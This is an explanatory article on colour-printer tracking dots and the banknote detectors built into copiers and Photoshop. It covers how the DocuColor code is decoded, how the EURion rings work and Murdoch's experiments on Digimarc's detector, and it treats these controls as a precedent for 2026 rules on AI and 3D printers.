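# What printer tracking dots and banknote-detection software teach about mandated AI restrictions

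## Counterfeit money and the controls built into copiers, printers and software

Many colour laser printers and copiers print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page. These tracking dots identify the machine, so police who find a counterfeit banknote can look for the person who bought the printer. A second control, built into many copiers and image-editing programs, detects banknotes and blocks their reproduction. Manufacturers and central banks developed the two controls between the 1980s and 2004 because they feared that cheap colour copying would make counterfeiting easy for anyone with access to an office.

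Governments now want similar controls on newer machines. Laws from 2026 deal with marks in content made by artificial intelligence (AI) and with 3D printers that can make gun parts, and some governments also require AI systems to refuse certain requests. The banknote controls have run for decades, so they are a useful place to look for evidence about how such rules turn out.

### Why colour copiers alarmed central banks

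For a long time a counterfeiter needed a printing press. Few people could imitate the combination of unusual paper, finely engraved portraits and intaglio printing used in US banknotes. An intaglio press forces paper against an engraved plate at high pressure, which gives the note a distinctive feel.

Colour photocopiers weakened this protection. Paul Dunn, who chairs a trade association of hologram makers, dates the first reports of copier-made banknotes to an Interpol conference in Madrid in 1977 (Dunn (2022), *Dr Paul Dunn: Holography anti-counterfeiting potential 'cannot be overstated'*). His industry sells a rival remedy, but that does not affect the date. As copiers and scanners spread in the 1980s, eight central banks set up a shared test centre. Central Banking's *To play the counterfeiter* describes how the centre's technicians try to forge banknotes with ordinary commercial equipment.

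The fullest account of the threat is the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), in which a committee of experts advised the bureau that prints US banknotes. In 1985 only two companies sold colour copiers, and each machine cost more than $40,000. By 1992, 21 companies made colour copiers and printers, and about 30,000 colour copiers were in use in the United States. By 1993 one model cost $13,500. A home user could buy a reasonable scanner for a few hundred dollars and a basic colour printer for $1,000 or less, and the machines took almost no skill to use.

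The sums were still small. Copier-made counterfeits came to $1 million in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992, while lithography, the traditional method of printing from plates, still accounted for 90% of fake notes. The growth alarmed the committee, because the total would reach $1.6–2 billion by 2000 if it kept doubling every year. That projection extends a very short run of figures by eight years, and the committee expected countermeasures long before the total got that high. But it explains the urgency, since officials were acting more on a forecast than on losses already suffered.

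The committee sorted counterfeiters into professionals, petty criminals and casual opportunists, and judged the opportunists the greatest threat to US currency, even though they were the least skilled. A professional prints in bulk, buys special supplies and involves other people, which gives leads to the Secret Service, the US agency that investigates counterfeiting. An office worker who stays late and copies a few $20 notes leaves almost no leads. Some early data fitted this view. Between October 1992 and June 1993 the Secret Service recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases of ink-jet counterfeiting, which together produced only 2,283 notes, worth about $66,000. In 23 of the cases the counterfeiter had passed a single $20 note.

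The committee had less evidence about how many ordinary people would try counterfeiting, so it used home taping as a comparison. In one survey, 40% of Americans over the age of ten had recorded music in the previous year. The committee inferred from this that many people will break a law if they have a reason, the means and little chance of getting caught. But most home tapers kept their tapes for themselves, whereas a counterfeiter has to pass the fake to someone, and the committee admitted that the analogy was "far from perfect".

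Manufacturers worried about losing the right to sell their machines. Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, told the journalist Jason Tuohey that the company had developed its first encoding mechanism in-house because "several countries had expressed concern about allowing us to sell the printers" (*Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents*, 2004). *Tracking dots in printers*, an online history that draws mostly on central-bank and European Union documents, reports that the whole industry feared governments might shut the business down or regulate it heavily if copiers became known as tools for counterfeiters. Crean's account is firmer evidence because it comes from inside a manufacturer, although he was recalling events from some twenty years earlier.

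### Marking the copy or refusing to make it

The 1993 committee discussed both remedies that the industry later used. One was a cheap circuit in every colour printer and copier that would print the machine's serial number inconspicuously on each page. Canon had already filed a European patent application for the idea, which the National Research Council cited. Investigators could use the mark to trace a fake note to the machine's owner. They could also identify fakes from the same machine and so estimate how much one counterfeiter had produced.

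The committee also expected the marks to be "an excellent deterrent against casual counterfeiting" once the public knew about them. But in a 2005 paper the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, complained that the Secret Service and manufacturers had worked together on the marks since at least the early 1990s without the public's knowledge. A mark cannot deter counterfeiters who have never heard of it, though it can still help police find them afterwards.

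The other remedy was a sensor that would recognise a banknote and stop the machine from copying it. The committee wanted the US Treasury to strongly encourage such sensors, but it was unimpressed by the first generation. Those systems stored only a limited number of banknote designs, many machines had none, and a person who knew electronics could probably bypass the controller. The committee therefore also proposed giving banknotes a distinctive feature that a sensor could easily detect, if possible one shared by several countries.

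Neither remedy was easy to add to the cheapest machines. Ink-jet printers accounted for the fastest-growing share of counterfeits made on copiers and printers, but many lacked the electronics needed to recognise banknotes, and adding them would have raised the printers' cost considerably. The committee already thought that a scanner, a computer and a printer together posed a greater danger than the office copier. In 2000 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, authorised work on a system to deter people from using personal computers to counterfeit money, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000).

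The result was the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), which lets software and hardware detect protected banknotes. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004), the system cannot track how anyone uses a computer or imaging tool, which distinguishes it from tracking dots. That is the developers' own assurance, but the system doesn't need to identify anyone, because a program can refuse to open a picture of a banknote without knowing who is using it.

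Tracking dots and refusals to copy also affect different people. The dots go on every page, so they reduce the anonymity of everyone who prints a letter or a leaflet, though they are of little use without sales records that connect a serial number to a buyer. A refusal affects only someone whose document the detector identifies as a banknote. That person can't use the machine for the task, even if the detector is wrong and they have done nothing improper.

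### Terms for marks and refusals

A *tracing mark* lets someone find the device or person that produced a piece of content. Tracking dots are tracing marks, because investigators can read a printer's serial number from a page and ask the distributor to identify the buyer.

A *provenance mark* shows what kind of tool made or altered a piece of content, without identifying the user. An example is a hidden signal in a picture that means only "an AI system generated this".

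A mark's *payload* is the information it carries. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reported that the payload on Xerox's DocuColor printers included the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. A mark's payload largely determines what kind of mark it is. If an AI company added an account number to the hidden signal in its pictures, a provenance mark would become a tracing mark, even though the pictures might look exactly the same.

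A *built-in refusal* is a function that stops a device or program from performing a task when it recognises a forbidden target. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Don't bother trying to scan and print your banknotes*, Adobe's image editor Photoshop had one by 2004 and would not process an image if it detected the pattern of a protected note.

A *compelled refusal* is a refusal built into a product because a government requires it. In an early example, Singapore banned the import of photocopiers without anti-counterfeiting devices. The central banks say companies adopted the system voluntarily, so by their account Photoshop's refusal is not compelled.

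A *false refusal* is a refusal of a lawful request that the detector mistook for a forbidden one. A copier would make one if it refused to copy a theatre ticket because the ticket's background resembled a banknote.

A *generative model* is an AI program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. It gains this ability through training, an automatic process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program reproduces the patterns in a large body of examples.

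An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. One example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, which people run and modify on their own computers. Copier manufacturers in the 1990s faced nothing similar, because a customer who wanted to remove the tracking dots had to tamper with a chip deep inside the machine.

### Timeline

- **Mid-1980s.** Xerox develops a mechanism that encodes a machine's identity on its colour copies. The date is approximate and comes from Crean, who said in 2004 that the company had pioneered the technology about 20 years earlier.
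- **About 1993.** A tracing arrangement between central banks and manufacturers appears to come into operation, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. Participating manufacturers mark the pages, and law enforcement agencies get help in reading the marks.
- **May 1997.** Singapore's ban on importing copiers without anti-counterfeiting devices takes effect.
- **May 2000.** The Group of Ten governors authorise a system against counterfeiting with personal computers.
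- **March 2004.** Central banks announce the Counterfeit Deterrence System. Some products already contain it by then, and Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) had reported in January that the developers were giving the code to the imaging industry free of charge.
- **October 2005.** EFF announces that its researchers have decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers. BetaNews' *EFF: Your Printer is Watching You* (2005) carries the news on 18 October.
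- **2026.** Legal duties to mark AI-generated content begin to apply, and laws address 3D printers that can make gun parts.

### What the banknote controls might predict

As far as the public record shows, no public statute in the United States or the European Union required either of the original controls. The 1993 committee thought a US law on source identification was worth encouraging if the Treasury found the marks cost effective, but the industry adopted them by arrangement instead. The European Central Bank's *Report on the Legal Protection of Banknotes in the European Union* (1999) stated that no member state legally required anti-counterfeiting devices in colour copiers or scanners. The bank had recommended such a requirement in 1998. In August 2004, five months after the CDS was announced, it was still pressing for EU rules that would bind makers and importers of hardware and software,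 according to Business Recorder (2004). Singapore is the exception, with a law that covered imports into its small market.

The earlier controls came from private agreements, while the new rules for AI and 3D printers often begin with a statute. This difference raises the question of how much the earlier controls can predict about the new ones. A statute is public from the start, so users can object to it and courts can review it, which they could not do with an agreement that outsiders had never heard of. A statute can also bind companies that would never have volunteered.

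But the banknote controls also benefited from conditions that had little to do with their legal form. The European Central Bank noted that Japanese companies belonging to a single trade association made virtually all advanced colour copiers, so there were few parties to persuade. Central banks also design the notes that copiers are supposed to block, so they can print a signal on them for the detector to find. Nobody can add such a signal to every gun part that a 3D printer might make or every harmful request that a person might type.

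## How printer tracking dots identify a machine

Tracking dots put a printer's serial number on every page in a form meant to go unnoticed. Each dot's position on a small grid determines which number it stands for. The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre across, according to ScienceBlogs' *new information about the yellow dots code* (2018), and pale yellow shows up so poorly on white paper that few people ever see them. Under blue light they look black, because yellow toner absorbs blue.

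Outsiders know most about the code on Xerox's DocuColor printers and copiers, which a team led by EFF decoded in 2005.

### Reading the DocuColor grid

A DocuColor machine repeats a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows across every colour page it prints, according to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*. Each of the 120 positions in the grid either has a dot or is empty, so it holds one binary digit, or bit.

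The top row and the leftmost column contain only check dots, which help an examiner find mistakes. The other seven rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from top to bottom. To read a column, the examiner adds up the values of the rows where that column has a dot, so dots in the rows worth 32, 4 and 1 make 37.

EFF's *DocuColor pattern interpretation* (2005), a program that decodes the grid, shows what each column means. Column 2 holds the minute, column 5 the hour, column 6 the day, column 7 the month and column 8 the last two digits of the year. Columns 11 to 14 hold the serial number, two decimal digits per column, and the examiner reads them from right to left. Some machines have six-digit serial numbers and need only columns 11 to 13.

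The program prints the value of column 15 without interpreting it, because the researchers never learned what it meant. They thought column 10 separated the serial number from the date. Peter Buck, who wrote a thesis on the dots, later found that column 10 distinguishes prints from copies, as ScienceBlogs reported. The machine fills the column when it prints a page from a computer and prints only the column's check dot when it copies one.

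### A worked example

Suppose a DocuColor machine with the serial number 00481736 prints a page at 14:37 on 9 March 2005. Its grid would look like this, if column 15 and the unused columns are empty apart from their check dots:

| Row value | 1 (check) | 2 (minute) | 3 | 4 | 5 (hour) | 6 (day) | 7 (month) | 8 (year) | 9 | 10 (print or copy) | 11 (serial) | 12 (serial) | 13 (serial) | 14 (serial) | 15 |
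|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | ● | | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 64 | | | | | | | | | | ● | | | | | |
| 32 | ● | ● | | | | | | | | ● | ● | | ● | | |
| 16 | | | | | | | | | | ● | | ● | ● | | |
| 8 | | | | | ● | ● | | | | ● | | | | | |
| 4 | | ● | | | ● | | | ● | | ● | ● | | | | |
| 2 | | | | | ● | | ● | | | ● | | | | | |
| 1 | ● | ● | | | | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | ● | | | |

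An examiner reads the serial number from column 14 to column 11. Column 14 has no dots below the check row, so it gives 00. Column 13 gives 32 + 16 = 48, column 12 gives 16 + 1 = 17, and column 11 gives 32 + 4 = 36. The date comes from column 8 (4 + 1 = 5, for 2005), column 7 (2 + 1 = 3, for March) and column 6 (8 + 1 = 9, for the day). Column 5 gives the hour, 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, and column 2 gives the minute, 32 + 4 + 1 = 37.

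Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so the machine adds a check dot in the top row when the count is even. Column 6 has two dots for the day, so the machine adds a third. Column 5 already has three, so it gets no check dot. Column 1 holds the check dots for the seven numbered rows, which must also have odd counts. The row worth 32 has four dots in columns 2 to 15, so the machine adds a fifth in column 1. Computer scientists call this a parity check because it tests whether a count is odd or even.

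Suppose a printed letter covers the dot in column 5 in the row worth 8. The examiner would read the hour as 4 + 2 = 6 and put the time of printing at 6:37 in the morning. But column 5 and the row worth 8 now have two dots each, when both counts should be odd. They cross at one position, so the examiner knows which dot is missing and can restore it. The same method finds a stray speck that looks like an extra dot.

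An examiner can't repair two errors in one grid. If both fall in the same row, that row's count stays odd, and the examiner sees two faulty columns without knowing which row to correct. Four errors at the corners of a rectangle leave every row and column count odd, so the false reading looks genuine.

The repetition across the page solves most of this problem. Beekhof, Voloshynovskiy and colleagues, in *Document Forensics based on Steganographic Anti-Counterfeiting Markings and Mobile Architectures*, worked out how often a reader would fail if the chance of misreading any one position were *p*. A single grid fails when it contains two or more errors, which happens with probability

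1 − (1 − *p*)¹²⁰ − 120*p*(1 − *p*)¹¹⁹.

If *p* is 1%, the formula gives a failure rate of about 34%. But the reader can compare several copies of the grid and accept whatever most of them show at each position. With five copies and the same error rate, the chance of failure drops below one in a million. Beekhof and colleagues considered blurry mobile-phone pictures and found that 10 to 30 copies would be enough for much higher error rates. Using more than 30 helped little.

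An A4 sheet has room for about 150 copies of the dot pattern, according to ScienceBlogs' *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts*, so a torn scrap can be enough to identify the printer. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it treats each misreading as independent, but a dark photograph hides whole groups of neighbouring dots at once.

Investigators must then connect the serial number to an owner. *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification* (van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel) describes a procedure in which a licensed laboratory extracts the code and sends it to the printer's manufacturer, which looks up the owner in its database. In a large office, the time of printing may be more useful than the serial number if the printer's clock is right, because dozens of people can share one printer but few will have used it at a particular minute.

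### How outsiders discovered the code

Forensic examiners knew about the dots before the public did. In 2001 Janis Tweedy published a classification of the patterns in an American journal for document examiners, which van Beusekom and colleagues later used. The general press followed in late 2004. In October *PC World* reported that Dutch investigators were tracing counterfeits through printers' serial numbers. On 22 November it published an article by Tuohey explaining how to look for the dots with an LED flashlight and a magnifying glass. He reported that several companies encoded a serial number and a manufacturing code on every document their colour laser machines produced.

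This established that the dots existed, but nobody outside the system could read them. EFF's *Machine Identification Code Technology Project* therefore asked the public for samples. Volunteers printed up to eight standard test sheets on their own printers or at a local print shop, then mailed them unfolded with a form giving the manufacturer, model and, if possible, serial number. The serial number mattered most because it gave the researchers a known number to look for in the pattern. Hundreds of submissions arrived, according to the newspaper column *Privacy worries?*.

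When the researchers magnified a DocuColor 12 page tenfold under white light, the dots were very hard to make out. At sixtyfold the dots were obvious, but too few fitted into the microscope's view to show the overall pattern. The researchers finally saw a complete grid at tenfold magnification under a blue LED flashlight.

EFF staff technologist Seth Schoen, intern Robert Lee, and volunteers Patrick Murphy and Joel Alwen then compared the dot patterns on the sheets. EFF also credits Andrew "bunnie" Huang with some of the research. Two sheets from one machine, for example, have the same dots in the serial-number columns but different dots in the minute column if they were printed in different minutes. By October 2005 the team could read the grid, and anyone with a DocuColor printout could enter its dots on a web page to get the printer's serial number and the time of printing.

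In those months, Xerox acknowledged that it provided the dots to the government, and the Secret Service acknowledged a deal with selected manufacturers, but EFF noted that neither had revealed what information the dots contained. Measuring the dots revealed that they encoded the date and time. Before the decoding, EFF had described the code as a serial number and a manufacturer's name, without mentioning a timestamp. Xerox had also indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code, which the decoding disproved.

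The Secret Service also said it used the information only in counterfeiting investigations. Examining test sheets under a microscope can show what a mark contains, but not who reads it or why, so it can't verify that claim.

### Codes on other manufacturers' printers

In 2005 Schoen said that EFF believed other manufacturers' dots contained the same information as Xerox's. Later research only partly confirmed this. Buck decoded a second code that HP, Kyocera, Lexmark and Ricoh all used. ScienceBlogs reported that this code included the time of printing, but a reader later pointed to a passage in Buck's thesis concluding that the date and time were "not part of the pattern". The thesis is the better source for what Buck found. If Buck is right, an examiner could learn from this code which printer produced a page, but not when.

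The largest of these studies came from Dresden. Richter, Escher and colleagues wrote software that automatically finds and decodes the dots in a scanned page, described in *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018). They tested it on 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden's announcement, *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). They found four coding systems, one of them previously unknown, with grids of 48, 64, 69 or 98 points, as Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* reported.

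Accounts differ on how much of this the software could read. Techdirt wrote that the researchers extracted the manufacturer's name in every case. In its German statement, *Geheime Daten auf dem Druckpapier* (2018), the university said only that they decoded most of the information. The sample was also a limited guide to current machines. Part of it came from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which had studied the dots since 2005, so some of the printers may have been old by 2018.

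Examiners can learn about a printer even from a pattern they can't decode. Tweedy sorted the codes into 13 classes, mainly by the vertical distance between one repetition of the pattern and the next. Van Beusekom and colleagues automated the measurement and tested it on 67 pages that EFF's volunteers had sent in. Their program found the correct distance on 61 of them, or 91%. Examiners can use this distance to identify the class of printer that produced a page, and rule out a suspect's printer if it belongs to a different class.

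Some patterns remained undecoded. The operator of a copy shop found one with 18 dots, apparently on a grid of 16 by 32 positions, and ScienceBlogs asked its readers to help decode it. The pattern stayed the same whatever the page's date, time or content, which suggests that it encodes the printer's serial number. The operator knew that number but still could not work out how the dots encoded it. Even so, two pages with the same 18 dots would probably come from the same machine, so an investigator with access to a suspect's printer might be able to match a page to it without decoding the dots.

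Some manufacturers mention the marks in their documentation, but none has explained exactly how they work, according to a 2014 paper by Maya Embar and colleagues, which Schneier quotes in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*. Most of the companies the Dresden researchers asked declined to comment.

### Why a page without visible dots may still carry a code

People worried about the dots wanted a printer that didn't make them, and EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* seemed to identify some. Most models on it are marked "yes", but every Oki and Samsung model is marked "no", as are many of Xerox's Phaser printers.

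A "no" means only that the testers saw no yellow dots, and they might have missed them. Van Beusekom and colleagues found that some printers seem to put dots only around the printed parts of a page, leaving blank the large white areas where an examiner would most easily spot them. The dots also appear only on colour pages, so a tester who printed in black and white would find none.

A printer could also mark pages using banding, a defect in which laser printers tend to leave faint light and dark stripes across the page. Researchers at Purdue University had found ways to reduce banding, and Purdue News reported in 2004 that the same methods could make a printer embed a traceable signal in its output. Such a signal would need no yellow toner, and a blue flashlight would not reveal it. The Purdue work shows that this is possible, but not that any manufacturer does it.

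In 2015, EFF added a warning to its printer list that documents obtained under freedom-of-information law suggested a secret agreement covering all the major manufacturers. EFF did not know whether this was true, but it advised people to assume that every modern colour laser printer encodes its serial number in some way. By 2017, it considered this likely for all recent commercial models, including those marked "no" on the list, which it has stopped updating.

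That is sensible advice for someone whose safety depends on anonymity. It is weaker as a factual claim, because it rests on documents about an agreement rather than on marks found in those printers. Inspection couldn't refute it either, since a tester could always have missed marks made by an unknown method.

A "yes" is stronger evidence, though it can also be wrong. A poorly adjusted printer may scatter yellow specks, and printers also use small dots to mix shades of colour, a technique called dithering. Several models on the list carry the comment "dithering?". Even when the dots are clearly deliberate, seeing them does not reveal what they encode.

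### Hiding the code

When the dots first became news, a Xerox researcher told the press that "standard mischief won't get you around" the chip that produces them. Slashdot's *Color Laser Printers Tracking Everything You Print* (2004) repeated the remark.

The Dresden researchers' free software, DEDA, adds yellow dots to the empty positions of the grid so that a reader can no longer recognise or decode the original pattern. It does not change the chip, and the printer still prints its code. TU Dresden presented the tool as protection for whistleblowers and cited the arrest of the American leaker Reality Winner, which it attributed to the dots.

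The error checks in the DocuColor code protect it well against smudges and torn paper, but they offer little defence against someone who knows how the code works and alters it deliberately. They can repair one accidental mistake in a grid, and a majority vote among the repeated copies of the grid corrects mistakes that differ from copy to copy. But if someone adds the same dots to every copy, the vote produces the altered pattern.

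Publishing the codes made them easier both to read and to hide, because nobody can mask a grid with extra dots without knowing its layout. For the same reason, a tool that covers a known yellow pattern may not hide a code that researchers have not found, and a user has no simple way to check.

Forging another machine's code is harder than hiding one's own. Someone who prints false dots on an ordinary colour laser printer also gets that printer's real dots, and the two patterns interfere. Beekhof and colleagues therefore considered forgery difficult, though they acknowledged that some models print no dots. A forger with one of those models would avoid the interference. The DocuColor grid has no secret key or digital signature to prove that a Xerox machine printed it, so a valid pattern is good evidence of its source but not proof.

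### Deliberate marks and accidental traces

Printers also leave unintended traces. Gears wear unevenly, drums get scratched and motors vary slightly in speed, which all affect how toner lands on the page. Forensic researchers call these traces intrinsic signatures because they arise from the printing process. TU Dresden's *Project Description* attributes them to electromechanical imperfections and to differences in construction between models. Tracking dots are an extrinsic signature, which a manufacturer adds on purpose.

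The accidental traces are much less precise because they change with printing conditions and in most cases identify only the model. Richter and colleagues explain that they turned to the dots for this reason, since the dots give a serial number directly. An examiner usually needs a suspect's printer to compare wear and banding, but can use the serial number from a DocuColor grid to find a suspect through the manufacturer's records.

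The term *tracing mark* covers only marks that someone added deliberately. A scratch on a printer's drum may help convict a forger, but the company didn't choose to put it there, and a government couldn't usefully require it.

The definition also requires the mark to lead to a particular device or person. Suppose a printer marked its pages with only its manufacturer's name. The mark would narrow the search to perhaps millions of machines, and no sales register could narrow it further. It would be a provenance mark, because it identifies the kind of tool but not the user.

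A mark that names only the printer's manufacturer can still identify a machine in some circumstances. If a confidential memo leaks from an office with ten printers, only one of them made by Canon, the word "Canon" on the page identifies the printer to anyone who has the office's equipment list. But almost any fact about a document can identify its source if the group of suspects is small enough, so a definition that counted all such facts would make every provenance mark a tracing mark. A more useful test is whether the mark alone distinguishes one device from all the others that use the same kind of mark, as a serial number does but a manufacturer's name does not.

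## How copiers and software recognise and refuse a banknote

A copier that refuses banknotes has to recognise them while the customer waits, whereas a printer can add tracking dots to a page without analysing what is on it.

Early copiers tried to recognise notes by their ordinary features. *Image processing device and method for identifying an input image*, a 1990s patent from the Japanese electronics company Omron, describes one such design. The copier scanned the sheet four times. It searched for the note's watermark on the first pass, measured the note's edges on the second to find its position and angle, and checked for a red seal in the expected place on the third. If it found the seal, it blocked the copy on the fourth pass. This was slow, and damage to the note could spoil the measurements. Such a copier could also store only a few designs, as the National Research Council had complained,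 and it could not recognise a note that appeared after it left the factory.

Like the council, the engineers wanted notes to carry a feature that machines could detect, and they proposed printing one small pattern on every protected document. A copier then has to recognise only that pattern, including on notes designed later. Central banks have applied this idea in two separate systems. Colour copiers search for a group of printed rings, while Photoshop and similar programs search for a digital watermark.

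### The EURion constellation

*The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) describes the pattern of five circles that copiers search for. Each circle is 1 mm across and usually yellow, but often green or orange. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, discovered the pattern after a colour copier refused to reproduce banknotes. He named it after the constellation Orion, which it resembles, and EUR, the currency code for the euro.

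Banknote designers disguise the rings as part of the artwork. On the £20 note in use in 2004 they were the heads of musical notes, on euro notes they sit among stars, and on the redesigned $20 note they are the zeros in a scatter of small yellow 20s. A news report in June 2004 described these hiding places and said that imaging software detected the rings too. Clayton (2004), in *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, corrected the claim about software, explaining that the rings stop copiers but Photoshop detects banknotes another way.

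Yellow suits both the rings and tracking dots because a scanner measures red, green and blue light separately, and a faint yellow mark shows up dark in the blue measurement. Another Omron patent, *Image processing method and device and scanner and printer equipped with same*, by Sonoda, Akagi and colleagues, uses the blue signal to find yellow marks.

Kuhn wrote that a matched filter can easily find the rings. The filter moves a template of a ring across the picture and calculates how closely each spot resembles it. The detector then checks whether the rings are arranged correctly. Nieves, Ruiz-Agundez and García Bringas list the conditions for a match in *Recognizing Banknote Patterns for Protecting Economic Transactions*. The picture must contain at least one complete constellation of rings, with fixed measurements, in green, orange or yellow. The constellation can lie at any angle, since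 turning the page does not change the distances between the rings.

Clayton reported that five rings on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to make one copier indicate that it had found currency. *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) reports that the rings were also necessary for detection on the copier tested, so it would copy an item that lacked them. Both findings may come from a single machine, and other models could use additional checks.

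Clayton had heard that Omron invented the EURion constellation but called this hearsay. The first Omron patent makes the claim more plausible, because Omron's engineers recommended placing identical marks along the outline of a shape and one more in the centre. The constellation has four rings around a fifth.

### The watermark for personal computers

Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended* explains that the Counterfeit Deterrence System relies on a digital watermark embedded in the note's artwork. The watermark consists of slight variations in the image that people don't notice but a program can measure, so the system uses no separate visible symbol. Digimarc, an American company that specialises in digital watermarks, developed the system for the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), through which central banks work together against new methods of counterfeiting.

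When a program detects the watermark, it stops and displays a message saying that the application does not support unauthorised processing of banknote designs. The message directs the user to rulesforuse.org, a website with information about the law in different countries. In May 2004 Murdoch listed Photoshop, Jasc's image editor Paint Shop Pro, HP printer drivers and Canon scanner software among the products that contained the detector. The system is still in use, and Digimarc (2026) still names the world's central banks as customers.

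### How Photoshop users discovered the refusal

Adobe released Photoshop CS in autumn 2003 without telling customers about the detector. Some noticed that the program opened files more slowly than expected, according to Network World's *No can scan* (2004). The explanation emerged when a user reported on Adobe's online forum that Photoshop would not open a picture a customer had sent. The picture showed a $20 note as a flag fluttering in the wind, in colours nothing like real money.

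At first people disagreed about whether Photoshop refused to open images of banknotes. Larmon, in *Photoshop CS Adds Banknote Image Detection, Blocking?*, asked other photographers to try it. One replied that a new $20 note had opened, while others found that the old design opened but the new one produced an error message.

On 7 January 2004 Kevin Connor, Adobe's director of product management, wrote to the Bank of Canada that the online outcry "has finally begun", a little later than he had expected. The next day Foster, writing from the Federal Reserve, forwarded Connor's email to other US officials, commenting that the situation was "unfolding much as we anticipated" (Foster, 2004, *Cat's out of the bag*). The central banks had given Adobe material for answering journalists and telephone callers, but nothing suitable for an internet forum, so Connor drafted a statement and asked the Bank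 of Canada to approve it.

In the draft, Connor wrote that Adobe had tried to "largely satisfy government requests" without affecting normal use. Foster had thought the draft needed only minor edits, but the statement Connor posted on 8 January left out that phrase. Connor told customers that Adobe had added the detector at the request of a consortium of central banks, and that other companies' products already contained it. He also admitted that the detector would block people who scanned their own banknotes for legal purposes.

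The next day Adobe confirmed the story to the Associated Press, whose report appeared as CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*. Connor said the company had kept quiet because the bankers asked it to, and that an average customer would never encounter the feature. The security expert Gene Spafford thought Adobe should have told its customers prominently, while Bruce Schneier praised the technology. Many customers worried mainly about what Adobe might block next, such as copyrighted or adult pictures. Connor replied in his statement that the technology belonged to the central banks, which had no reason to restrict anything except banknotes.

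### A detector that its users could not inspect

Adobe and Jasc said publicly that adding the detector was optional, but neither could see how it worked. According to Murdoch, they received a finished component that took in a picture and reported whether it contained a protected note, but no source code or details of the method. The Federal Reserve and its partners refused to explain the technology because they feared that counterfeiters would try to defeat it.

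Because of this secrecy, a customer in 2004 had to trust a component that even the company selling the program could not read. Spafford wondered what the component might be doing besides detecting money. Bradner (2004), in *Cisco next time?*, had tested Photoshop on the banknotes in his house and wondered whether the program had reported him. The central banks answer in CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* that independent testing confirmed that the system does not affect privacy, but they do not name the testers.

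Adobe could still judge the detector by its results. It said publicly that before accepting the version in Photoshop CS, it had rejected earlier ones offered by the central banks because they mistook too many other pictures for banknotes. A software company can find such errors by running many ordinary pictures through the detector, but it can't find out this way whether the detector also does something that those pictures never trigger.

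The sealed component also created a problem for open-source software, whose source code anyone can read and change. Murdoch and Laurie (2004) pointed out in *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* that programs under the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, could not include the component. If the central banks published its source code to solve this, a counterfeiter could remove the detector. Murdoch and Laurie also asked which products would need a detector. An image editor such as GIMP is an obvious candidate, but people can also process pictures with general-purpose programming languages.

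### Murdoch's experiments

When the Photoshop story broke, many people assumed that the program searched for the EURion constellation. Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, tested this by automatically generating altered pictures of banknotes and recording which the software refused.

He first tested a section of a £10 note that contained all of the note's known EURion constellations, and the software did not treat it as currency. He then tried a section one column of pixels wider, which the software refused even after he blanked out the constellations. The constellations were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a refusal.

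Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro also refused to open a picture of part of the new $20 note, even though it contained no constellation. Slight changes were enough to make the picture acceptable, so it was close to the limit of what the detector could recognise.

Some people thought printers recognised money by its colour histogram, a count of how many pixels have each colour. To test this, Murdoch made a tiled version of the $20 picture with the same histogram, and both programs opened it. The detector must therefore depend on how the colours are arranged, not only on how much of each there is.

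Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro also agreed on these borderline pictures, which would be unlikely if their detectors had been written independently. Murdoch found the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock symbol, in the code, and news reports later confirmed that Digimarc had written the detector. US officials evidently thought of it as a watermark too, since Cameron (2004), in *Adobe & the BEP*, forwarded a news story about Photoshop to colleagues as an "article about the digital watermark".

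Murdoch next measured how much of a note the software needed to recognise it. He scanned an English £20 note at 3,524 by 1,906 pixels and cut squares of different sizes from across the scan. The smallest square the software recognised was 319 pixels wide, about 1.5% of the scan's area. In other parts of the note, the software needed larger squares. Murdoch and Laurie found that the detector responded especially strongly to areas that resembled screen angle modulation, a security technique that varies the angles of very fine printed lines.

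The software quickly refused ordinary pictures of banknotes and quickly opened ordinary photographs, but it took a few extra seconds on borderline pictures. Murdoch suggested that this is because the detector runs a series of tests and adds up a score. If the score rises high enough, the software refuses the picture at once, and if it falls low enough, the software opens the picture. Otherwise, the detector runs a slower and presumably more accurate test.

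Murdoch and Laurie later traced the program's calculations as it ran. The detector divides the picture into segments, sharpens them and applies a frequency transform, which describes a picture as a combination of repeating patterns, from coarse to fine, in each direction. It also gives more weight to values that stand out from the average of their neighbours. A further step uses log-polar coordinates, which describe a point by its direction and the logarithm of its distance from the centre. Rotating or resizing a picture becomes a shift in these coordinates, so watermark designers often use them to find a signal in a rotated or resized picture.

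These experiments are strong evidence that the software did not use EURion, because a single refused picture without rings is enough to show that the rings are unnecessary. They show less about the watermark, because Murdoch and Laurie could follow the calculation only in outline, did not publish a full account of the signal, and studied the 2004 versions of the software.

### Lawful uses that the software refused

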